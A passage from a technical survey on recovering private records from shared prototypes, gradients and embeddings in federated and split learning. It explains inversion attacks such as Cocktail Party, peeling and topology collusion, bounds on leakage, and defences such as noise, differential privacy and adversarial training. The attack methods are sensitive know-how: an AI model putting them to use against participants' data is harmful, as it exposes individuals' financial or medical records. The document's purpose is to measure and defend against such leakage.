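A client that removes its own prototype from the shared average can recover the exact average of the other clients' prototypes. With two clients, this is the other client's prototype. Suppose two banks each compute the average amount of their fraudulent payments, and the mean of these two averages is 650 euros. If the first bank's average is 500 euros, it can work out that the second bank's is 800 euros. If the second bank had only one fraudulent payment, the first bank learns its exact amount.

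With larger classes, a prototype reveals much less about any one record. *PROTEAN* (2025) describes a system that detects network attacks, and considers an adversary who has the model's parameters and each participant's prototypes. It reports that inverting a prototype recovered at most the average profile of a class of attacks, not individual records. Such a profile can still be sensitive if it reveals, for example, what kind of fraud a bank fails to stop.

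### Sums over clients

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server compute the sum of its clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 5, 8 and 2. A and B agree on the number 40, A and C on 22, and B and C on 15. A sends 5 + 40 + 22 = 67, B sends 8 − 40 + 15 = −17, and C sends 2 − 22 − 15 = −35. Each message looks random, but the three add up to 15, the sum of the updates.

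Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* that secure aggregation guarantees only that the server learns nothing about the clients' updates beyond their sum. The sum itself may still reveal something about each client.

Secure aggregation also doesn't suit every exchange. Banks that exchange embeddings of boundary accounts need a separate embedding for each account, so a sum over many accounts would not help them much. In a vertical system with only one passive party, a sum over passive parties is just that party's embedding.

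An adversary can sometimes separate a sum of updates because an update contains many numbers, and each mixes the same records in different proportions. In a fully connected layer, every neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs. The gradient for neuron *i*'s weights is

*g*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the layer's input for record *j* and *a*ᵢⱼ depends on how that neuron affects the error on that record. A layer with 1,000 neurons therefore gives 1,000 mixtures of the same inputs. Summing over clients only adds more records to each mixture. If ten clients each take one training step on 100 records, starting from the same model, the server receives in effect the gradient of a single batch of 1,000 records.

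*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a party where several microphones record the same people talking at once, each picking up the voices at different volumes. Independent component analysis, a classic technique, can separate the voices without knowing the volumes, by looking for signals that are independent of one another and don't follow a bell curve. The attack applies this technique to gradients and also favours smooth images, since neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar.

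With a larger image network, the attack separated the gradients of a late layer into one embedding per image, then inverted each embedding by searching for a matching picture. Most of the embeddings were nearly perfect, and the attack worked on batches of up to 1,024 images. The average LPIPS, where lower means more similar, was 0.483 for batches of 32 and 0.509 for 1,024. On a simple network without the embedding step, LPIPS rose faster, from 0.082 with 8 images to 0.388 with 256. The attack needs at least as many neurons as records, and added noise can block it.

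*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) describes a more exact method for networks whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU. Each neuron in that layer responds to some records and outputs zero for the rest. If only one record activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's gradients, as in the previous section, gives that record exactly. The adversary then subtracts the record's contribution from the other neurons' gradients.

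Suppose the first neuron responds only to record A, the second to A and B, and the third to A, B and C. The adversary can recover A from the first neuron, use it to recover B from the second, and then use both to recover C from the third. ReLU makes a single embedding harder to invert, but here its zeros help the adversary separate the records.

An honest-but-curious server recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 this way. The method requires the gradient of a single training step, so it doesn't apply directly to federated averaging, in which clients usually take several steps before sending an update.

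### Several sums of the same updates

Some federated systems have no central server. Each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours in a communication network, and secure aggregation hides the individual models. Participants with different neighbours receive different averages, which they can combine if they collude.

Suppose A and B collude against C and D. If A receives *C* + *D* and B receives *C* + 2*D*, subtracting A's sum from B's leaves *D*, and subtracting *D* from A's sum leaves *C*. If both receive *C* + *D*, the second sum adds no information. The colluders need at least as many independent sums as there are hidden models. They can't separate the hidden models if everyone is connected to everyone else with equal weights, because all participants receive the same average. A participant with only one neighbour doesn't need to collude, since it can subtract its own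 model from the average.

In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used methods from cryptanalysis to recover the weights together with the models when both are secret. With ten participants, six of whom colluded, the attack's list of candidates included all the correct weights in 98 per cent of trials. With 20 participants and 14 colluders, it did so in 72 per cent.

These are high shares of colluders, and the lists contained many wrong candidates, about 1,500 on average in the six-colluder case. The colluders can rule some of them out if they know which participants are connected to each other. Yu and colleagues found that gradient inversion produced recognisable pictures even from some wrong candidates. But the attack may not reveal which participant sent which model.

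### Large groups, independent records and a single release

Averaging can hide individual values well. When records are unrelated, the average of *n* values allows an R-squared of only 1/*n* for each value, as the previous section showed. Elkordy and colleagues proved a similar result for secure aggregation. Their upper limit on the information that a sum of *N* updates reveals about one of them shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N* for large *N*.

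The main term in their limit is

(*d*/2) log(*N*/(*N* − 1)),

where *d* is the number of independent directions in which the updates vary. This agrees with the earlier formula for Gaussian features, because an R-squared of 1/*N* corresponds to −½ log(1 − 1/*N*) = ½ log(*N*/(*N* − 1)) in each direction. With 20 clients, that is about 0.04 bits per direction. But a model with 10,000 independent directions could then still reveal 370 bits per round by this term alone.

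In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the estimated leakage fell below 5 per cent of the information in a batch of data, but it rose with the number of training rounds. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data independently from the same distribution, which is rarely true of different banks.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) objects that this kind of limit describes average leakage and gives no worst-case guarantee. For example, if only one bank has customers with a certain type of loan, the other banks' updates may be zero for the parameters tied to that loan type. The sum then equals that bank's update for those parameters, however many banks take part.

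Releasing an average repeatedly also weakens the protection. Suppose a bank reports that its nine fraudulent payments average 400 euros, and a month later that ten average 460. The new payment was 10 × 460 − 9 × 400 = 1,000 euros. The same subtraction recovers the embedding of a new record from two versions of a prototype, as long as the encoder hasn't changed and the recipient knows the number of records.

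Federated Harmony protects data mainly by sharing averages. *Harmony-based data integration for distributed single-cell multi-omics data* (Yuan, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for laboratories that want to combine measurements of individual cells and remove the differences caused by separate experiments. The laboratories keep each cell's embedding private because earlier studies had inverted such embeddings. They share only the average embedding, or centroid, of each cluster of similar cells, along with counts and other summaries.

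The restriction reduced quality only slightly. In a test with blood cells from five samples, Yuan and colleagues measured how many samples were typically represented among a cell's nearest neighbours. The median was 1.07 before the correction, 3.79 when they pooled all the data and 3.76 with Federated Harmony.

Yuan and colleagues rate the risk from centroids as "minimal" because centroids contain little detail, but they report no attack on them. The rating is plausible for large clusters with cells from many people. But a rare cell type may form a small cluster, and the laboratories send updated summaries every round, about ten times in the blood cell test.

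In a larger test, Yuan and colleagues treated each of 40 donors as a separate laboratory, so each centroid was an average over one person's cells. This average hides the individual cells but may keep what they have in common, which in this dataset could include signs of severe COVID-19.

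## What decides how much of an input can be recovered?

Averaging over neighbours is a linear operation, so linear algebra shows exactly when an adversary can undo it. Linear algebra doesn't apply exactly to an encoder with several non-linear layers, but such an encoder is approximately linear for small changes to a record. Researchers use this approximation to work out which parts of a record an embedding preserves, without relying on any particular attack.

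### Directions that an encoder stretches or flattens

Suppose a record *x* changes by a small amount *δ*. Its embedding then changes by approximately

*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*) ≈ *Gδ*.

Here *G* is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the embedding changes with each feature. The singular value decomposition of *G* gives perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂, … and a stretch *σ*ᵢ for each. Moving the record by one unit in direction *v*ᵢ moves the embedding by *σ*ᵢ units. A direction can combine several features, such as more spending on food and less on clothes.

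For example, let *x*₁ be a customer's spending on food and *x*₂ the spending on clothes, both on a common scale. An invented encoder outputs

*z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂
*z*₂ = 0.01(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

It scales inputs by a factor of 1.41 along the direction in which both amounts rise together, but by a factor of only 0.014 along the direction in which one rises and the other falls.

A customer with the values (0.8, 0.6) has the embedding (1.4, 0.002). An adversary with the exact embedding can solve for both values, but finding the difference between them requires dividing *z*₂ by 0.01, which multiplies any error in *z*₂ by 100. An error of 0.002, from rounding or added noise, becomes an error of 0.2, which is as large as the difference itself. If the factor were zero, many records would share each embedding and an adversary couldn't tell them apart.

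### The Invertibility Loss bound

In work presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a limit on reconstruction error, which they call Invertibility Loss. Their adversary recovers the *k* most stretched directions and fills in zero for the others. For a record with *m* features and an embedding with *p* numbers,

InvLoss ≤ Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *x*)² + *C*, with *i* running from *k* + 1 to *d* = min(*m*, *p*).

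- ***v*ᵢ · *x*** is the part of the record that lies in direction *i*. Its square is the error from leaving that direction out.
- **The sum** starts at *k* + 1 because the adversary recovers the first *k* directions.
- ***C*** is the error of the linear approximation, which Xu and colleagues don't estimate.

In the example, an adversary with *k* = 1 learns only that the two amounts add to 1.4, so it estimates (0.7, 0.7). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which matches the formula. For a customer with the values (1, 0), the adversary estimates (0.5, 0.5) and the squared error is 0.5. The same encoder therefore exposes the first customer far more than the second. With *k* = 2 and an exact embedding, both errors are zero.

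The bound is an upper limit on the error, so it can show that an encoder leaks but not that it is safe. It can also be too low when a narrow embedding leaves out some directions. If the encoder sent only *z*₁, for example, *d* would be 1, the sum would be empty for *k* = 1, and the bound would be zero, although the actual errors would still be 0.02 and 0.5. The sum should run to *m* to include the missing directions. An adversary with auxiliary data could also do better than filling in zero by using averages and correlations.

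### How well the risk score tracks real attacks

Nobody knows in advance how many directions an adversary can use, so Xu and colleagues average over all values of *k*. Let *τ*ₖ be the sum in the bound for a given *k*, and *P*ₖ its weight. The risk score, InvRE, is

1 / (1 + exp(5(Σₖ *P*ₖ*τ*ₖ − *α*))),

where *α* is the mean of Σₖ *P*ₖ*τ*ₖ over the datasets. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means easier recovery. The weights are proportional to 1/*T*ₖ, where

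*T*ₖ = Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ/(*σ*ᵢ − *σ*ᵢ₊₁), with *i* running from 1 to *k*.

Adversaries get less weight if they use many directions or must separate directions with nearly equal stretches, which small disturbances make hard to tell apart. In the example, the weights are 0.67 for *k* = 1 and 0.33 for *k* = 2. The weighted errors are 0.013 for the first customer and 0.33 for the second. With *α* set to the average of these two errors, the scores are 0.69 and 0.31.

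Xu and colleagues compared the score with the error of three attacks on individual images. Two search for a matching input, and the third uses a generative network. In the horizontal setting, they attacked gradients from LeNet, a small image network. In the vertical setting, they attacked embeddings from the first block of ResNet-18, a deeper network. The table shows the range of correlations across the three attacks.

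| Dataset | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.54 to −0.66 | −0.41 to −0.67 |
| STL-10 | −0.67 to −0.75 | −0.49 to −0.68 |
| SVHN | −0.59 to −0.65 | −0.50 to −0.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet, four classes | −0.64 to −0.69 | −0.53 to −0.78 |

The correlations are negative, as expected, since a higher score should mean a lower error. Xu and colleagues give −0.41 to −0.67 as the range for all four datasets, but it covers only CIFAR-10. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for 17 to 45 per cent of the variation in error between images, which is enough to sort images roughly by risk but not to predict the error for a particular image. The errors were also averaged over short and long runs of each attack, with more weight on the short runs, so the comparison is less informative about a determined adversary.

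The correlations are much stronger, at 0.95 to 0.99, when Xu and colleagues group images by score and compare the groups' SSIM. Grouping averages out the differences between individual images, so the stronger correlations don't mean that the score predicts recovery any better for a single record. From the grouped results, they suggest that a score below 0.15 indicates minimal risk and one above 0.45 indicates high risk. They derived both thresholds from 32-by-32-pixel images, and there is no reason to assume they hold for payment records.

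### A lower limit from Fisher information

To show that an encoder is safe, an auditor needs a lower limit on the error. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, derive one for encoders that add random noise to their output. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an observed embedding changes with the record. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *s*, the Fisher information matrix is

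*I* = *G*ᵀ*G*/*s*².

The average of the Fisher information matrix's diagonal entries is called dFIL. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased attack has a mean squared error per feature of at least 1/dFIL. In the example with *s* = 0.1, dFIL is about 100, so the error is at least about 0.01.

An attack is unbiased if its reconstructions of a record, averaged over fresh draws of the noise, equal the true record. Real decoders are biased because training on squared error pulls their estimates towards the average record.

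This bias can make an attack more accurate. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) studied the related problem of recovering training data from a finished model. Their bound splits the error into variance and squared bias. An adversary can reduce the variance by making its answer depend less on what it observes, but this increases the bias. For example, an attack that always answers with the average has zero variance.

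The Cramér–Rao bound can therefore greatly overstate the protection. If *s* is 10 in the example, the bound gives a minimum error of 100. But if both features have a variance of 1, always guessing the average gives an error of 1.

### Adding the adversary's prior knowledge

Maeng and colleagues fix this with the van Trees inequality, which covers biased and unbiased attacks alike:

MSE ≥ 1 / (E[dFIL] + *J*).

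*J* measures how much the adversary knows before it sees the embedding. For independent Gaussian features with variance *v*, *J* is 1/*v*. This prior information adds to the information from the embedding.

The table applies both bounds to the example, with two independent Gaussian features of variance 1. Guessing the average gives an error of 1, so R-squared is one minus the error.

| Noise *s* | Minimum error, unbiased attacks | Minimum error, van Trees | Lowest error any attack can reach |
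|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With little noise, both bounds are far too pessimistic about privacy. They allow an R-squared of 0.99, although no attack can exceed 0.51. This is because dFIL averages the squared stretches, so the strongly stretched direction far outweighs the nearly flattened one. Maeng and colleagues therefore warn against using dFIL to rank two different systems.

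The van Trees bound also shows how much noise to add. To guarantee an R-squared of at most 0.32 in this example, dFIL must not exceed 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.46.

Maeng and colleagues tested the bounds on synthetic Gaussian records with 784 features, using a random linear encoder to turn each record into 10,000 noisy numbers. The error of an unbiased attack matched the Cramér–Rao bound exactly, while the error of a biased attack fell below it. The van Trees bound held for both attacks.

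For real images, they had to estimate *J* from data, and they first added noise to the raw images to make the estimate stable. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the bound held on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With 0.01, an attack on CIFAR-10 achieved an error below the bound. Maeng and colleagues suspect that the estimate fails because natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pictures. Customer tables may have the same problem, for example if one column is the total of several others.

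The bound also requires the encoder to be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the features to be continuous, which excludes yes/no columns. A system that sends exact embeddings gets no protection from the bound, because without noise the Fisher information is infinite and the minimum error is zero.

The van Trees bound applies to the average over many records, so some customers may be more exposed than the average. Maeng and colleagues explain that the averaging is necessary because, for any single record, an attack that always outputs that record is right without using an embedding. Xu and colleagues define Invertibility Loss with the best inverse chosen separately for each record, so the loss is always zero if the definition is taken literally.

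### Combining Fisher and Shannon information

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, define leakage as the adversary's certainty about its reconstruction. Certainty alone is an odd measure, because an adversary who always gives the same answer is perfectly certain and has learned nothing. They exclude this case by considering only unbiased attacks. Their measure, FSInfo, is

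−(1/2*m*) E[*m* ln(2πe) − ln det *I*].

The determinant, det *I*, is the product of the squared stretches, each divided by *s*², so a nearly flattened direction lowers the score considerably. In the example with *s* = 0.1, the determinant is 4, which gives a minimum error of 0.5 for unbiased attacks and is far more informative than the 0.01 from dFIL. But a biased attack can reach an error of 0.49, so even in this example the limit doesn't hold for real decoders. The gap becomes much larger with more noise.

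Deng and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the matrix to save computing time. The diagonal shows how strongly each feature affects the embedding on its own, but not whether two features have almost the same effect. In the example, food and clothes each affect the embedding strongly, but the embedding reveals little besides their sum. The diagonal version doesn't account for this, so it gives 0.01 again.

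Deng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between FSInfo and a trained decoder's results on each of two image networks. Each correlation is calculated from only four points, one for each place they cut the network, and almost any two quantities that change steadily with depth would correlate strongly over so few points.

### Depth helps only when the network discards individual detail

If each layer of a network uses only the previous layer's output, no layer can contain more information about the input than the one before it. Cutting the network at a later layer therefore seems to make the embedding safer, but how much safer varies greatly.

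Xu and colleagues cut ResNet-18 after its first, second or third block and found that later cuts made reconstruction harder. On STL-10, their risk score fell from 0.73 after the first block to 0.47 after the third, but on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 0.56 to 0.54. With the cut after the second block, the generative attack still reached an SSIM of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on STL-10, so the reconstructions kept most of the visible content.

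Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, trained decoders on the outputs of many layers in several networks. They regard a mean squared error below 0.02 as a good reconstruction. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Cut after | Numbers in the embedding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-152 | Block 48 | 16,384 | Below 0.02 |
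| IR-152 | Block 50 | 8,192 | 0.057 |
| VGG19 | Layer 17 | 65,536 | Below 0.02 |
| VGG19 | Layer 30 | 32,768 | 0.066 |
| VGG19 | Layer 39 | 32,768 | 0.137 |
| Vision Transformer | Layer 6, the last | 32,896 | Accurate pictures |

Liu and colleagues conclude that depth protects an input only once the network's representations mainly encode the picture's class rather than its individual details. This shift happens late in IR-152 because its residual connections carry each block's input forward alongside its output. It never happens in the Vision Transformer because that model keeps a separate vector for every patch of the picture up to the last layer.

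One can find the transition without running an attack by measuring how far a class's embeddings lie from their average. Tight clusters leave little room for differences between individual pictures, and the derived lower limit on the remaining uncertainty about the input rises as the clusters shrink. Cluster size alone isn't a reliable way to compare layers, because dividing every embedding by ten would shrink the clusters without hiding anything from an adversary, who could multiply by ten again.

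The transition also depends on the data. With simple handwritten Japanese characters, VGG19 reached it only around layer 43. Beyond that layer, a decoder trained on digits tended to turn the characters into zero-like shapes from its auxiliary data.

Liu and colleagues tested only images, so these layer numbers are not evidence about payment data. Still, their results give little reason to expect depth to protect inputs much in a system like FedGraph-VASP, whose encoder has two layers and keeps a separate path for each node's own features.

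### Wider embeddings preserve more

Each additional number in an embedding gives the adversary another equation. In the linear approximation, an additional number can increase how much the embedding stretches a direction but never reduce it. An embedding with fewer numbers than the record must flatten some directions completely, though this hides little if the features are strongly correlated.

Deng and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 and found that wider versions had higher leakage scores and gave clearer reconstructions. In VGG-9, cutting the network at a later layer sometimes leaked more than cutting it at an earlier one when the later layer was wider. They conclude that width increases leakage substantially, while depth reduces it more moderately.

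The number of outputs doesn't by itself determine how much of an input can be recovered. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, VGG19 had 32,768 outputs at both layer 30 and layer 39, but the error doubled between them. Block 50 of IR-152 has half as many outputs as block 48 and resisted inversion better, but its 8,192 outputs would still be enough to preserve a CIFAR-10 picture completely, since each picture has only 3,072 values. The outputs evidently encoded something other than the complete picture.

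Leakage also depends on how long the network has been trained. Deng and colleagues found that it was high in an untrained network, fell early in training and rose again as training continued. They attribute the later rise to memorisation of the training data. Part of the change may come from the leakage measure, which assumes a fixed amount of noise. This gives a higher score to a network that outputs larger numbers, even though larger numbers wouldn't help an adversary who has the exact embeddings.

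### What the adversary already holds

An adversary who already knows part of a record has fewer unknowns to recover. If the bank in the example knows that a customer's food spending is 0.8, it can subtract this from *z*₁ = 1.4 to get 0.6 for clothes, even though the encoder nearly flattens the difference between the two. In general, knowing some features removes their columns from the Jacobian, so the smallest stretch among the remaining directions is at least as large as before.

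In a vertical system, the bank's own features don't pass through the retailer's encoder, so the bank can only subtract features that both of them hold. The final prediction, however, combines both parties' features. With Luo and colleagues' equation-solving attack on the drive diagnosis data, the adversary would need at least 38 of the 48 features to recover the rest exactly.

When only one feature is missing, the adversary needs to know very little about the model. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, studied logistic regression with a passive party that holds a single feature. The active party could reconstruct that feature perfectly from enough predictions, even if it knew only the sign of each parameter involved.

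The adversary can also use correlations between its own features and the hidden ones, as Luo and colleagues' generator did. But a better-informed adversary doesn't necessarily learn more from the embedding. Suppose a Gaussian feature has a variance of 1 and the embedding has a dFIL of 1. Without other knowledge, the van Trees bound gives a minimum error of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the bank can already predict the feature with an R-squared of 0.75, the remaining variance is 0.25, *J* rises to 4 and the minimum error falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The bank may end up with a more accurate value, but the embedding can remove at most 20 per cent of the bank's remaining error, compared with 50 per cent without the prior knowledge.

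### A weak recovery, and how much it proves

Some embeddings seem to resist inversion. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (Hashimoto, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes devices that cooperate on predictions without sharing their inputs or models. Each device converts its internal features into a "consensus embedding" of 256 numbers, in a format all the devices can use.

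A curious participant can obtain training pairs from the unlabelled images that the devices share to establish this format. Hashimoto and colleagues used such pairs to train a decoder on CIFAR-10. On test images, the typical error was 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the SSIM stayed below 0.17. None of the reconstructions clearly showed what was in the picture.

Weak recovery is plausible here. A picture has 3,072 values and the embedding has only 256, so around each picture there are at least 2,816 independent directions in which a small change has almost no effect on the embedding. Hashimoto and colleagues also train the embeddings to agree across devices with different networks, which does little to make the encoders preserve fine detail.

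However, Hashimoto and colleagues don't compare their decoder's errors with those from guessing the average image. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so guessing the average would give a typical error of about 0.25. By this estimate, their decoder reached an R-squared between about 0.15 and 0.36. The upper end is similar to the 0.32 in Commey and colleagues' audit, so the embeddings may have revealed a good deal about brightness and colour even though the pictures were unrecognisable.

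There are also signs that the attack was weak. Hashimoto and colleagues tried only one decoder design, trained on pixel error. Its SSIM was also no higher than 0.17 on the devices' internal features, although these contain at least as much information as the embeddings computed from them. For encoders trained from scratch, the outputs looked like noise. A decoder that learns nothing from its input should output the average image, which is a smooth blur, so the noise suggests that something went wrong in training.

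These embeddings still reveal the class of a picture, so an adversary could learn that it showed a ship without reconstructing a recognisable image. With pretrained encoders, the system's own output layers classified CIFAR-10 images from the embeddings with about 94 to 96 per cent accuracy in the setting used for the privacy test. Hashimoto and colleagues limit their conclusion to this set-up and leave stronger attacks to future work.

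What an attack recovers is a lower bound on what an embedding leaks. A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, because a better one may succeed. Maeng and colleagues point out that researchers have broken several encoding schemes that once seemed private, citing attacks on InstaHide and NeuraCrypt. Sometimes an attack's own results show that its decoder was weak. Liu and colleagues found that reconstructions from residual networks occasionally improved slightly at deeper layers. A deeper layer can't contain more information about the input than an earlier one, so the decoder must have left some of the earlier layer's information unused.

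Liu and colleagues also tested a stronger attack, giving the decoder richer inputs and a better architecture. This reduced the error by 35 per cent at block 40 of IR-152, from 0.018 to 0.012, but by only 14 per cent at block 50, from 0.057 to 0.049. The small gain at block 50 is better evidence of lost information than a single failed attack would be, although it doesn't rule out that another decoder could recover more.

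Hashimoto and colleagues could have made their result more convincing with a positive control. If the same decoder, trained on the same number of pairs, had reconstructed pictures well from an early layer, its failure on the consensus embeddings would be harder to blame on the decoder.

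## Which defences lower recovery, and at what cost?

A retailer that has to send embeddings can add noise to them, train its encoder to discard private detail, let the bank compute on the embeddings without seeing them, or share less. Each defence reduces accuracy or adds computing time, and an adversary who knows about the defence can often undo part of it.

### Adding noise

Suppose an embedding contains a purchase amount *x*, scaled to a variance of 1, and the retailer adds independent Gaussian noise with variance *s*. The bank receives *z* = *x* + noise. The covariance of *x* and *z* is 1, and the variance of *z* is 1 + *s*. The best straight-line estimate therefore has

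R² = 1² / (1 · (1 + *s*)) = 1/(1 + *s*).

As with averages over neighbours, no decoder can beat this if *x* is Gaussian, but a non-linear one may do so for other features.

If the retailer sends the same amount *T* times with fresh noise each time, the bank can average what it receives. Averaging divides the noise variance by *T*, so

R² = 1/(1 + *s*/*T*) = *T*/(*T* + *s*).

| Releases | *s* = 4 | *s* = 64 |
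|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

Noise that limits R-squared to 0.2 after one release of an embedding allows 0.8 after sixteen releases of the same embedding. FedGraph-VASP sends embeddings in each of 50 rounds. If every round sent the same embeddings, keeping R-squared at 0.32 would require noise with about 106 times the feature's variance, or about ten times its standard deviation.

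Repetition within a single embedding has the same effect. If each of the 128 numbers contains the purchase amount plus independent noise, the bank effectively gets 128 releases at once. With *s* = 4, R-squared is then 0.97.

The retailer could draw the noise once per customer and reuse it, so that the bank can't remove it by averaging. But if the customer's record changes, the bank can subtract the old embedding from the new one, which cancels the noise and reveals the exact change in the embedding.

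### Why the decoder must be retrained

An auditor could train a decoder on clean embeddings and then apply it to noisy ones. In the example, this decoder would return *z* unchanged, which is correct without noise. With *s* = 4, its squared error is 4 and its R-squared is −3, so the noise appears to give excellent protection. A decoder trained on noisy embeddings learns to divide *z* by five and reaches an R-squared of 0.2.

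A fair test therefore trains a new decoder on new pairs collected from the defended encoder. A real adversary can often do the same. A bank that has the encoder can run its own accounts through it and apply the published defence, and an adversary who plants records receives their embeddings with the defence already applied. The number of pairs also matters, since Decoy's encodings resisted inversion when two time series had leaked but not when 128 had.

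### What differential privacy adds

An R-squared score describes one decoder, whereas differential privacy limits what any decoder can learn. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, use the local version, in which each sender adds the noise before sharing anything. Let *M* be the random process that turns a record into a noisy embedding. For any two possible records *x* and *x′* and any set *O* of outputs,

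Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *O*]

must hold. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a customer gambles. With ε = 1, an embedding can multiply the odds by at most *e* ≈ 2.7, so the bank can become at most 73 per cent sure. This limit holds whatever auxiliary data the bank has and however good its decoder is.

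Budgets add up over releases, so sixteen releases with ε = 1 each have a total budget of 16, which allows the odds to change by a factor of almost nine million. The bank can still average the releases, but differential privacy lets the retailer track the running total and either divide a fixed budget among the releases or stop sending.

Local differential privacy severely degrades embeddings, because the noisy version must be close to random to hide the whole vector. If each of 128 numbers lies between −1 and 1, two embeddings can differ by up to 256 in total. At ε = 1, the basic Laplace mechanism then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 362 to each number. Better mechanisms need less noise, but Fenaux, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series*, reject local differential privacy because of this degradation.

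A weaker definition, metric differential privacy, replaces ε with ε times the distance between the two inputs. With ε = 1, the odds can change by a factor of 1.1 for embeddings 0.1 apart, but by 22,000 for embeddings 10 apart. It could hide whether a customer spends 200 or 210 euros but still reveal that the amount isn't 5,000.

Tsai and colleagues reduce the damage further by letting users choose what to protect in a text, such as names or illnesses. They compare the embeddings of sentences with and without the sensitive words, learn which dimensions change, and add most of the noise to those. They describe the guarantee as comparable to that of uniform noise "up to constant factors", but the constant can be large. With their settings, a dimension rated completely harmless gets about a thousandth of the uniform noise, so an adversary would look there for anything correlated with the protected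 words.

### Adaptive noise

The adaptive noise that Xu and colleagues developed uses the directions that an encoder stretches or flattens, as described in the previous section. For each record, the client takes these steps:

1. It computes the directions and their stretches.
2. It draws Gaussian noise and splits it into the same directions.
3. It removes the noise from the most stretched directions, which make up about 60 per cent of the total stretch, and from the flattest ones, which make up the last 5 per cent.
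4. It adds the remaining noise to the embedding.

According to the paper's formula, noise in direction *i* increases the reconstruction error in proportion to 1/*σ*ᵢ², so it has little effect where the stretch *σ*ᵢ is large. The defence adds no noise to the flattest directions, where *σ*ᵢ is smallest, on the assumption that adversaries can't use them.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 embeddings from the second block of ResNet-18. The attack searched for matching pictures with a generative network.

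| Defence | Accuracy | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 0.006 | 0.830 |
| Plain noise | 65.0% | 0.021 | 0.570 |
| Adaptive noise | 68.4% | 0.023 | 0.502 |
| Smallest 90% of numbers set to zero | 51.8% | 0.021 | 0.664 |
| Random 90% of numbers set to zero | 30.5% | 0.021 | 0.617 |

Plain noise reduced accuracy by 10.34 per cent of its original value. Adaptive noise reduced it by 5.65 per cent and made the reconstructions slightly worse than plain noise did. On STL-10, accuracy fell by 6.24 per cent with plain noise and 2.98 per cent with adaptive noise.

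The remaining leakage is large. CIFAR-10 pixels have a variance of about 0.06, so an MSE of 0.023 corresponds to an R-squared of roughly 0.6. A decoder trained on noisy embeddings might recover more, especially because the method adds no noise to the most stretched directions. If the most stretched direction corresponds to a customer's total spending, the bank receives that total exactly.

In Xu and colleagues' measurements, processing ten images took less than 2 milliseconds without the defence and 8 to 9 seconds with it, about 5,000 times as long. Most of the extra time goes into computing the directions for every image. These measurements contradict their statement that the defence barely increases the running time in vertical systems.

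### Training the encoder to discard private detail

In adversarial training, the retailer trains its encoder together with a decoder that plays the attacker. The decoder learns to recover the features, and the encoder minimises

*L*ₜₐₛₖ − *α* · *L*ₐₜₜₐ𝒸ₖ,

where *L*ₜₐₛₖ is the prediction error, *L*ₐₜₜₐ𝒸ₖ is the decoder's reconstruction error and *α* sets how much privacy counts. The two networks take turns, so the encoder gradually drops details that help the decoder but not the prediction.

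Adversarial training can produce an encoder that resists only the decoder it trained with. For example, the encoder could flip the sign of the number that contains the purchase amount. The old decoder would then be badly wrong, but a new one would learn the flip and recover the amount exactly. Measuring how well the encoder resists new decoders therefore requires a test with a freshly trained one, because the score at the end of adversarial training only covers the old one.

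Another approach penalises the mutual information between the input *X* and the embedding *Z*, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. With *Y* as the outcome to predict, the encoder minimises

*λI*(*X*; *Z*) − *I*(*Y*; *Z*).

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for images, so each method uses a substitute. How well the penalty works depends on that substitute.

#### InfoDecom

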